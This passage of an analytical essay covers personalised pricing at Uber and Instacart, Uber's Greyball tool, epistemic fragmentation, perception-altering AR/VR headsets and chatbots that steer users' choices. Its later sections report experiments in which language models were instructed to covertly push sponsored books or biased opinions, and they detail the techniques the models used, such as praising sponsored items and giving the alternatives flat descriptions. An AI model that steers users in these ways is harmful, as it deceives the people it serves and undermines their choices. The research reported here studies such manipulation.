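| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract fuel, insurance and drivers' other costs. Uber's data had no usable fares for the year before the change, so the "before" figures for Uber's share come from earlier years. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

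Uber's mean share stayed the same while it kept 38 per cent more per hour. This can happen when Uber takes a larger share of higher fares, because the mean counts every trip equally. If Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its mean share per trip is 25 per cent, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the data, with Uber's share rising as the passenger paid more. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

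Uber replied that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that its average share had been stable for several years and that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip. The study also found a stable mean share, although Uber calculates its share differently, deducting passenger discounts and some fees. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber added that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion in three months, up from a year earlier. But total pay can rise while hourly pay falls if more people are driving.

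The 258 drivers are a small part of a UK workforce of about 100,000, and those who signed up with a campaign group may have had more complaints than most. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. The evidence that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is much stronger because it comes directly from the records.

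Dynamic pricing also made drivers' experience a worse guide to their pay. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay from more than 60 facts about each trip. The model trained on 2021 trips explained 84 per cent of the variation in pay in 2022. The model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average every time would have. The model trained on 2023 trips did well again on 2024. The new system therefore had patterns that could be learned, and drivers may learn them in time, though each driver has only her own trips to learn from, while the model had those of many drivers.

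The study did not compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip, so it does not establish whether Uber varies that pay by driver, as Ines's company does. Uber has denied personalising fares to individual drivers. But its chief executive told investors, in a call that Binns and colleagues quote, that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He may have meant only that Uber sends different trips to different drivers.

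In October 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain how they set individual prices and pay. They include Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Those with gig workers must hand over the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to adjust each worker's pay. The orders are requests for information, so they are not evidence that any of the nine has done anything wrong.

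### A false map for officials

Shoppers in Instacart's tests could buy items at the prices they saw, such as eggs at $4.79. In Portland, Oregon, however, Uber showed some people cars that did not exist.

Uber started operating in Portland in December 2014, when its drivers were still illegal there, and city officers tried to catch them by ordering rides. Uber responded with Greyball, a tool for marking particular accounts. *The New York Times* revealed the tool in March 2017, and the City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017) summarises its reporting. A marked user might see a fake version of the app with "ghost cars", or might be told that no cars were available. Fortune (2017) reported that Portland's investigators found Uber had marked 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers.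 The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) says the tool's purpose was to evade regulators in Portland and other cities.

Uber first defended Greyball as a way of refusing rides to people who broke its terms of service. According to the Portland Mercury, Uber's lawyer told the city that the company had worried about its drivers being fined, and that the same technology could decorate the cars on the map for local sports teams. So a harmless feature already gave Uber the ability to show different people different maps. Uber later said it would stop using the tool against regulators, and in 2017 the US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation.

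An officer looking at her own phone could not tell whether the evening was quiet or the map was false. If Uber had marked both her and a colleague, they would have learned nothing by comparing phones, like the two couriers who get the same message. The officers needed to see an ordinary passenger's phone. Greyball became public more than two years after the officers ordered those rides.

### What Carmita Wood understood

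Shoppers and drivers know what a price and a commission are, but they lacked other people's figures. Miranda Fricker's work on hermeneutical injustice is about people who lack the concept they need to understand their experience. She distinguishes this from testimonial injustice, in which listeners discount what someone says because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is, as when a woman reports harassment and nobody believes her.

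In the 1970s, Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a senior scientist repeatedly touched her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She eventually left her job. When she applied for unemployment benefit and had to explain why she had left, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and officials turned her down. Fricker takes these details from a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller.

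People at the time might have called the scientist's behaviour flirting. Fricker argues that society's shared vocabulary did not fit women's experience because women had little part in the professions that shape it, such as law, politics and journalism. The scientist had no concept of sexual harassment either, but this did him no harm. This is partly why Fricker counts the missing concept as an injustice to Wood and not just bad luck for everyone.

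Brownmiller's account suggests that Wood understood a good deal of what was happening to her. She took the stairs to avoid meeting the man in the lift again, and she asked for a transfer before she resigned. The philosopher Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that people with little power can understand their own experience well even when the dominant vocabulary has no words for it. On this view, much of the ignorance in Wood's case belonged to people such as the officials who judged her claim. Milano and Prunkl follow Fricker's reading of Wood, but also accept that a group can have its own concepts that the rest of society ignores or refuses to adopt.

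Wood could have known from her own experience that this man was wronging her, but she could learn only from others that men were doing the same to many other women. Learning this turned a private misery into something that a court or an employer might have to deal with. A courier could similarly feel cheated by her app without knowing that it sets a separate price for each worker.

### How isolation could keep a harm from being recognised

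In Wood's case, the gap existed because women were excluded from public life. Milano and Prunkl argue that personalised technology can produce the same kind of injustice by separating people from one another. They begin with the three stages described earlier, in which someone forms a concept, society takes it up, and individuals apply it to themselves. All three stages depend on what they call epistemic infrastructure, meaning the places and institutions through which people share what they know, such as libraries, social networks, and seminars like the one Wood's breakthrough depended on.

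Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people cannot see what others are shown. People in a seminar room hear the same talk and can see each other hearing it, but someone watching a video that YouTube recommended doesn't know what it recommended to anyone else. Fragmentation can occur even when everyone is shown the same thing. In the Instacart tests, a quarter of the groceries had the same price for everyone, but a shopper at home could not have known that.

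People in this position have trouble at each stage. A woman who sees only advertisements for badly paid jobs has no reason to suspect a pattern, so she is unlikely to look for a word for it. Users who develop a concept of a new harm may have no way to get the company to use it. Social media platforms, for example, moderate posts using fixed categories they chose themselves. A person may also fail to apply a concept she knows well because she has been given a plausible reason not to. For example, an employer may truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she lacked a qualification, but she does not learn that the requirement mostly screens out people like her. Milano and Prunkl add that these failures will do the most damage to groups that already suffer discrimination, because biased software affects them most.

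One of Milano and Prunkl's examples fits their argument badly, because isolation has little to do with it. Teenage girls often know that the pictures on Instagram are posed and filtered, and many have discussed this at school, yet the pictures can still make them feel worse about themselves. Milano and Prunkl count this as a failure to apply a concept and attribute it to repeated exposure to sexist ideals.

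Obtaining one's own profile may not help much either. Uber drivers got their data through legal requests, but it was hard to interpret, which is another of the barriers Milano and Prunkl identify. Each driver's data typically arrived as 40 to 45 disorganised files. Nothing in them linked payments to trips, so the researchers had to match the two by their times. A driver who did this alone would still not know how her pay compared with anyone else's.

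### Secrecy or isolation?

The internet also brings people together. Milano and Prunkl agree that it has never been easier for members of marginalised groups to contact one another, and they accept that some isolation is welcome because anonymity lets people try out ideas without being judged. Wood had to meet the right person at Cornell, whereas Consumer Reports recruited many of its shoppers by email and social media and then compared their screens over video.

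But people look for others with the same problem only if they think they have one. Someone who believes an old friend has lost interest in her won't go online to find others whose friends have gone quiet. In the cases where a harm came to light, organisations did most of the investigating. Consumer groups compared the grocery prices, a campaign group and a university pooled the drivers' records, and a newspaper exposed Greyball. Personalised harms can therefore be discovered, but these cases don't show how many others remain hidden.

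These cases also support Milano and Prunkl's argument that isolation can keep people from applying concepts they already have. In each case, people understood the relevant concept, such as commission, discrimination or a fair price, but had no reason to think it applied to them. There is much less evidence that isolation stops people from forming new concepts. Veena Dubal, for example, described algorithmic wage discrimination even though gig workers were already getting their offers individually on their phones. Milano and Prunkl point out that people can usually identify a missing concept only in hindsight, which makes this part of their argument hard to test.

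Secrecy might also explain much of what has been attributed to fragmentation. Secrecy means that a company hides how it sorts people, or that it sorts them at all, whereas fragmentation means that people cannot see what others get, even if the company has explained how it sorts them. The Facebook study points mainly to secrecy, because participants corrected their mistakes by looking at their own hidden posts, without needing to see anyone else's feed. The Instacart tests point to fragmentation, because every price was visible to some shopper, and shoppers discovered the differences without learning how Instacart had assigned the prices.

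An experiment could test whether underpaid couriers fail to recognise their position mainly because of fragmentation, where each sees only their own offers, or because of secrecy about how the app sets pay. Researchers would take couriers whose app sets individual prices and randomly assign them to four groups. One would get a notice explaining how the app sets pay, another would see other couriers' offers, a third would get both, and the last neither. Later, the researchers would ask all of them to explain their latest pay, without hinting that anything might be wrong with it. If seeing the offers helped underpaid couriers recognise their position and the notice did not, fragmentation would be the main obstacle. If the notice worked just as well, the problem would be secrecy, which the company could end with a short written explanation.

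A second experiment could hold secrecy constant. One group of couriers would get a secret pay cut of 10 per cent, and another would get secret cuts that varied from person to person but averaged 10 per cent. Both groups would be free to talk. If the first group was quicker to work out what had happened, the variation must have made the cut harder to recognise. Researchers could also test the claim about new concepts by recording whether either group came up with its own name for what the company was doing.

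New York requires many companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A shopper who reads the notice learns that her data was used, but she still can't tell whether she is paying more or less than other people.

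## Devices that change what people see and hear

Uber showed the Portland officers false maps, but they could still look up from their phones to see whether a car was coming. If they had been seeing the street through a headset, they would not have had that check, because software could have added or removed cars.

Headsets, smart glasses and hearing devices can change what a person sees and hears of her surroundings, whereas censors and feeds affect which messages reach her. People are also less likely to question the source of what they see directly than the source of a message. A courier who reads "typical fee: €4.25" knows that the company wrote it and may wonder why, but hardly anyone who sees a chair wonders who put it there.

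### Adding things and removing them

Virtual reality replaces a person's whole view with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality adds virtual objects to her view of the real world, and researchers often call it mixed reality when those objects seem to share the room with her. Diminished reality removes real objects from view. *Real-Time Object Substitution for Mobile Diminished Reality with Edge Computing* (Ke and Wang, 2023) describes it as the counterpart of augmented reality.

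A person wearing a headset such as Apple's Vision Pro or Meta's Quest 3 sees the room on screens in front of her eyes. Cameras on the headset film the room, and software works out where the surfaces are and edits the picture before it is shown. To remove a sofa from the picture, the software also has to invent what was behind it. According to *Image Amodal Completion* (2022), it fills the gap to match the floor or wall, which lets a furniture shop's customer remove her old sofa from view before trying out a virtual one.

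Many lighter glasses have transparent lenses that add an image to what the wearer already sees. *Transparency and Scission in Augmented Reality* explains that the real background shows through this image and distorts its colours. These glasses can therefore add a sign much more easily than they can hide one.

People may welcome having some things removed from their view. In *FocusAdapt* (2026), participants arranged a room and assembled blocks faster and with less mental effort when they saw less clutter. But they wanted to control what disappeared and to keep some objects unrelated to the task.

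### Walking in a circle without knowing it

Virtual worlds are often larger than the rooms in which people explore them. Redirected walking deals with this by creating a small mismatch between the user's movements and those of the scene. As she walks straight ahead, the software slowly turns the scene to one side. She corrects her course to stay on the virtual path, and so walks in a curve across the real floor. This works because people tend to trust what they see when it conflicts with their sense of balance and the feeling in their muscles.

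Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, measured how large the mismatch can be before people detect it. They described changes to turns and distances with a ratio called the gain:

$$g=\frac{\text{movement in the virtual scene}}{\text{real movement}}$$

Participants wore a headset in a darkened room and moved through a virtual model of the German city of Münster. The gain is the ratio of virtual movement to real movement, so at a gain of 0.5, a person has to turn 180 degrees to see the scene turn by 90. After each turn or straight walk, participants had to say whether the virtual movement had been smaller or larger than the real one. In a third experiment, they had to say whether their real path had curved left or right.

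| Movement | Range people could not reliably detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the spot | Gain of 0.67 to 1.24 | The scene turns 90° while the body turns anywhere from 73° to 134° |
| Walking forwards | Gain of 0.86 to 1.26 | The scene moves 4.3 to 6.3 m while the person walks 5 m |
| Walking in a curve | Radius of 22 m or more | The person veers by up to 13° over 5 m and thinks the path is straight |

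People can still notice a mismatch within these limits. Participants could not answer "I don't know", so someone who noticed nothing would still be right about half the time by guessing. Steinicke and colleagues set the threshold at 75 per cent correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A person who perceived the mismatch on half the trials and guessed on the rest would score 75 per cent on average.

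However, the participants were looking for the mismatch and had little else to do. The University of Hamburg's *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking* says that people are quite good at detecting these manipulations when they concentrate on them, so someone absorbed in a game might miss larger ones. The figures also come from only about a dozen people per experiment, two of whom were among the researchers.

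Later measurements vary. A radius of 22 metres means turning the walker by about 2.6 degrees per metre, but *Rethinking Redirected Walking* also cites a limit of 4.9 degrees, which would shrink the radius to about 12 metres. *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (2025) lists an undetected range of 0.68 to 1.44 for the length of a jump, wider than the range for walking. It also reports that a 110-degree field of view widened the range of gains people accepted. Steinicke and colleagues used a headset with a field of view of only 40 degrees. For turns, *On Rotation Gains Within and Beyond Perceptual Limitations for Seated VR* (2022) cites a range of 0.28 to 1.2 when people had only sound to guide them. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025) reports that sensitivity also depends on walking speed, gender, previous exposure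 and individual differences.

The method needs far more space than a living room. Steinicke and colleagues estimated that keeping someone walking endlessly in a circle without noticing would take an area of about 40 metres by 40 metres.

### What people notice when nobody warns them

In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023), Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested 21 participants without telling them to expect any manipulation. Participants wore a headset with a camera attached and had to click a mouse when a red box on a real monitor turned green. When the headset showed a virtual green box over the red one, 15 clicked, although the virtual box was slightly transparent and misaligned. The headset also played a ringtone and other sounds during a memory task, and 7 of the 20 people whose interviews survived said they had at first thought such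 sounds were real.

In another task, participants counted playing cards that floated in front of them while the monitor behind the cards showed an increasingly conspicuous message asking them to raise a hand. The headset did not hide the message, but it kept 13 participants from noticing it, and they responded only after the cards had gone. Ten of these 13 were among the 16 participants whom the researchers had told to stay aware of their surroundings.

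False images also affected how people handled true ones. Four of the eight trials in the round with virtual boxes had no virtual box. In those four, 39 per cent of clicks were unusually slow, compared with 6 per cent in the previous round. One of the four came before any virtual box had appeared, but Cheng and colleagues report that people became slower and more cautious after seeing one.

Newer headsets produce more convincing virtual objects. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Real?*, gave 26 people an Apple Vision Pro and asked them to tidy a desk, among other tasks. The software made a waste bin look like a flower pot, and 22 people gave up on throwing their paper away because they thought there was no bin. Eleven participants realised that the flowers were virtual, but assumed the pot was too and never considered that it might cover a real object.

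People sometimes acted on what the headset showed them even when they knew it was virtual. Between tasks, 23 of the 26 participants walked around at least one virtual obstacle, although only three thought the obstacles were real. One of the others reasonably explained that a virtual object might be hiding a real one. When the headset put different logos, patterns or slogans on identical goods, the designs influenced the choices of 22 or 23 people in each category, many of whom knew the designs were virtual. Participants paid nothing for the goods, so real shoppers might be more careful.

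Software can also replace the entire view. In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) switched 20 people from the live camera picture of a room to a 3D reconstruction of it and then manipulated what they saw. Nobody noticed the switch, and only one person noticed the manipulation. Participants could not detect the switch in a second run, even after the researchers told them there had been a manipulation.

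People who noticed something odd usually assumed the cause was harmless. Fourteen of the 20 people Cheng and colleagues interviewed first thought of glitches, and some thought the false images were meant to help them. In *Inception Attacks* (2024), researchers secretly replaced the home screen and web browser of a virtual reality headset with copies. Only one of 27 users voiced any suspicion. Fourteen later recalled differences between the real and copied versions, but 13 of them had attributed these to glitches or normal variation. One daily headset user said they would have blamed a system update.

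None of the participants in Wang and colleagues' study initially suspected hostile intent either. But people in a laboratory have good reason to trust whoever runs the study, and the researchers acknowledge that their cover story about evaluating apps may have encouraged harmless explanations. Most participants in these studies were also young people at universities. The experiments therefore show that current headsets can mislead people who are not on their guard, but not how quickly the public would become suspicious after a few well-publicised cases.

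Knowing the other person can help someone notice that a conversation has been altered. In a second experiment from *Inception Attacks*, an interviewer spoke to 12 people in a virtual world, and the researchers replaced some of the live speech with recordings. Two became suspicious, both among the four who already knew the interviewer. One had asked a question and got no answer, and the other found the interviewer oddly impersonal.

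### Abuse through connected home devices

An abusive partner can use ordinary household devices to make someone doubt her senses. SBS's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* carries a 2018 *New York Times* report based on more than 30 interviews with domestic abuse victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman said her air-conditioner switched itself off. Another said the code for her front-door lock changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Abusers controlled such devices remotely through phone apps. The same report, quoted in CE Pro, a trade publication for home technology installers, describes helpline callers who "felt as if they were going crazy".

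These women heard a doorbell that really did ring, but they did not know why it rang. A guest could have confirmed the sound but not who had caused it, and a faulty doorbell would have seemed a reasonable explanation. A victim who says her partner is making it ring may sound less believable than someone who blames the wiring.

Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, argue that smart home devices give their owners "ultimate power" over the partners they live with, and make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. This is close to what Harris means by domination, because one person controls the devices and the other only experiences the results. Legal Momentum, a US women's rights organisation, relays a warning that remotely changing the temperature or switching on the lights may not violate a court's no-contact order.

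The interviews show that this abuse happens and what it is like, but not how common it is. They probably miss many victims who still think a device, such as a thermostat, is broken.

### Taking the headset off

A person who suspects that an object is virtual can check by touching it. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study found touch more reliable than sight, because a virtual block offers no resistance to the hand. In Wiesing, Comadran and Slater (2025), *Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality*, a virtual experimenter invited 49 people to sit on a chair, and only 20 per cent sat down without checking for a real chair.

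Taking the headset off is a more general test, but people need a reason to do it, and those who blame a glitch may keep it on. Someone who depends on a hearing aid can't check a conversation by removing it, because she may hear nothing without it.

Some effects also continue after people leave virtual reality. In Wiesing and colleagues' study, a virtual experimenter put a tablet in a drawer. When participants visited the corresponding real room a week later, 45 per cent expected to find a tablet there. The University of Toronto's *Larger than life* (2026) reports that people perceive their bodies as larger in virtual reality, and still do after taking the headset off. McManus, Seifert and colleagues (2025) note in *Allocentric spatial representations dominate when switching between real and virtual worlds* that people can also be surprised by which way they are facing.

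People wearing headsets can best check what they see by asking someone who isn't wearing one. Two headset wearers may see different things even when they sit face to face. In *Not Seeing Eye to Eye*, 52 pairs did so, with some virtual objects swapped around for one person in each pair. Talking could reveal such a difference, but if both headsets show the same false object, it will only reassure the pair that the object is real.

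Cheng and colleagues want every headset to have a reliable way to turn off all virtual content, and Wang and colleagues propose a similar mode for checking what is real. Either feature would protect a user from a dishonest app but would be less useful against a dishonest manufacturer, who would also control the feature.

### What smart glasses can do in 2026

The glasses that people can wear in the street are much less capable than the headsets in these experiments. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses have a small display in one lens for information such as messages and directions. Sutrich (2026), in *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*, calls them brilliant but finds too little to do with them. The X By Xreal a01+ glasses, reviewed in Tom's Guide's *I tested the $299 X By Xreal a01+ AR glasses*, serve mainly as a wearable screen. Either kind could show a false message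 or misleading directions, but neither can convincingly erase a person from a street.

Fears about glasses that edit people's surroundings all day are therefore forecasts. In *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023) already argue for "perceptual human rights" in anticipation of everyday augmented reality. Wang and colleagues expect misleading product overlays in augmented-reality shopping fairly soon, but the virtual obstacles they describe would matter only if people wore such devices continuously.

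## AI systems that steer choices and opinions without being noticed

Software can also steer people through ordinary text, without changing what they see of the street. Suppose Ines asks a chatbot which other delivery company she should ride for. A friend who wanted her at his own company would add his reasons to what she already knew. The chatbot can do that too, but it also chooses which companies to mention, describes each one and answers her follow-up questions. If one company has paid for the recommendation, the chatbot may dwell on that company's bonuses and the others' accident records without saying anything false.

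Steering means moving a person towards a choice or opinion that the system's operator wants, whether or not the operator discloses this. Harris calls control over a person's evidence epistemic domination, and steering is one way of using that control. The chatbot has less control over Ines than her own company does, because she can look up the other companies elsewhere. But she will do so only if she thinks the chatbot's answer needs checking.

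### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they usually happen in the open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can assess, and a coercer takes away her other options. Deception is one kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief influences someone secretly. But a manipulator can also play on a person's guilt without changing her beliefs, or tell her the truth in an order that favours one conclusion.

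Nudges, which are changes to how a choice is laid out, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in nutrition labels, which inform people openly. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, though it may be justified. On their view, manipulation always does some harm, even when it leaves a person better off, because it undermines her ability to act for reasons she recognises as her own. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight, for example, would be glad but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

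Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology is unusually well suited to manipulation. Companies can learn people's weaknesses from their data, and an app can adapt to those weaknesses during use. When Uber drivers tried to close the app, for example, it reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal. People also stop noticing an interface once they are used to it and attend only to what it shows them. Many drivers probably saw through the reminders, as Susser and colleagues concede. How often people see through such attempts can't be determined from a definition of manipulation.

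### One sponsored book in five

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far a chatbot could steer shoppers and how many of them noticed. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers treated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

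One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that retrieved five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. In the placement group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to push people towards the sponsored books. The labelled group faced the same persuasion, but the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". In the concealed group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

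| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ reliably from one another.

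To measure detection, the researchers first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who answered no scored zero. The others named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. The table gives each group's average. In the persuasion group, 22.3 per cent noticed some bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, giving the group an average score of 17.9 per cent. The average was low mainly because most people noticed no bias, as those who did were usually right about which books were sponsored.

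This score is harder to interpret for the labelled group. A participant who saw the labels but took them for ordinary advertising could truthfully answer that she had noticed no bias and score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, so the figure of 35.1 per cent doesn't mean that two-thirds of the group missed the labels.

### What the chatbots did to the other books

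In the persuasion group, the models praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives and wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about each of the others. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two techniques had the strongest links to people choosing a sponsored book. The models chose when to use each technique, so the links may not be causal, and praise was so common that its own effect is hard to estimate. Still, much of the steering seems to have come from neglecting the alternatives. A dull description is harder for readers to discount than gushing praise, because they would have to know that the model could have written a livelier one.

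When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the models gave up much of what had worked. They had tailored their descriptions to the reader far more often for sponsored books than for others, and that gap halved, from 65 percentage points to 33. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Together, the changes in technique and wording statistically account for nearly all of the 20.5 points of persuasion that concealment cost. A company therefore has to choose between strong steering that some customers notice and weaker steering that hardly any do. The weaker kind still beat placement alone by about 14 points. (The labelled and concealed groups took part about two weeks after the other three, which makes comparisons between the two sets a little less secure.)

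After the shopping task, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. It fell by 3.2 points in the placement group and by 1.2 points in the search group, though the drop in the search group could be chance.

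Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong. People whom the chatbot had steered valued their books no less than the others did, but most people seem not to have valued them very much, since about two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. The sponsored books were also among the closest matches to what the reader had asked for, so steering her from one to another may have done little harm, whereas steering her choice of a loan or a job could do a great deal.

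### Steering people who have been warned

With the labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. Susser and colleagues hold that once a person learns of an influence, she takes it into account like any other, but this result fits poorly with that view because the labels should then have protected people.

They could reply that the labels disclosed very little and left part of the influence hidden. Participants learned which books the chatbot was promoting, but not that it was also adding warnings to the others and describing them carelessly. The debriefing supports this reply. Participants who had seen labels all along gave up their books about as often as those who had not, which suggests that the explanation told them something new.

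In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a holiday in New York and her father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels out of guilt, even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether his method shows the other person good reasons for it. All three persuasion groups fit this description, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and the models would have recommended whichever books were chosen.

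This experiment shows that steering can work without being hidden, and that hiding it made it weaker, though no experiment can settle what "manipulation" should mean. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does.

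### Advertising inside the answer

A chatbot can put advertisements in the middle of its advice, whereas a search page puts them in a separate place that people can learn to skip. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Even with a disclosure on the screen, about half noticed no advertising. When there was no disclosure, participants rated answers with advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without them. Once they learned about the practice, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

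Very few participants clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertisements, which left the explanation to the system they suspected. A shop assistant on commission could mislead a customer in the same way, but the customer would at least know who employs the assistant.

Salvi and colleagues write that by early 2026 large companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, after earlier calling advertising in chat a "last resort". They cite figures that 30 to 45 per cent of US consumers were using generative AI to research products, and that about 23 per cent had made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Running these models is expensive, so the companies have a strong reason to sell advertising. The study's results suggest that the effect on users' choices depends largely on what the company sells. A marked space beside the answer or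 at the top of a list resembles the placement condition, which barely changed what people chose. An instruction to the model about what to favour resembles the persuasion condition, and users can't see such instructions.

### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Shoppers at least know they are asking for advice, whereas someone using a writing assistant is trying to express her own opinion when the software offers to finish her sentences.

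In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants who saw suggestions were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for the side the model was instructed to argue. Few of them let the model write the post for them, and on average they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves.

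Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those without one. Most participants called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. When the assistant argued against participants' views, 30 per cent noticed the slant, compared with only 10 per cent when it agreed with them. People are apparently worse at spotting a bias they share, so an assistant could strengthen existing opinions with even less risk of being noticed.

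Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with 2,582 people and newer models in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In their first experiment, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions in favour of the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information can't fully explain the effect. People may infer what they think from what they find themselves writing. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions, so seeing them may be enough.

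Dolan reports that most participants who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and that most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, although similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so the effect might fade within days or build up with daily use.

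### How writers look to their readers

How others see a person is also part of her situation, and writing assistants can change it without her knowing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals for *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph from the writer's full text, a few bullet points or just a rating of how much the writer agreed with the proposal. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, most often because it expressed their opinion better.

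About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made the same writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme on 100-point scales. The writers also seemed better educated and richer. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model had only been asked to improve a finished paragraph.

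Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. A writer may find it hard to act on such a warning because she already knows what she meant, so she doesn't see how the paragraph would read to a stranger.

The researchers had more success when they changed the model's output. They generated several versions of each paragraph and used a second model to pick the one that best preserved the writer's apparent position. This roughly halved the added extremity, but the selected paragraphs made writers seem less clear and confident than the usual AI text did. The share who preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 per cent, so a developer who corrects the distortion may lose customers.

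Nobody seems to have planned for AI to distort how writers come across. Röttger and colleagues think the distortion most likely arises because developers train models to produce what human raters like, and raters may like confident, upbeat prose. Without intent, it isn't manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, but it still affects readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted more money to writers who had used AI, and AI-written paragraphs changed more minds than human-written ones. Both effects were strongest where the AI had most distorted how the writer came across.

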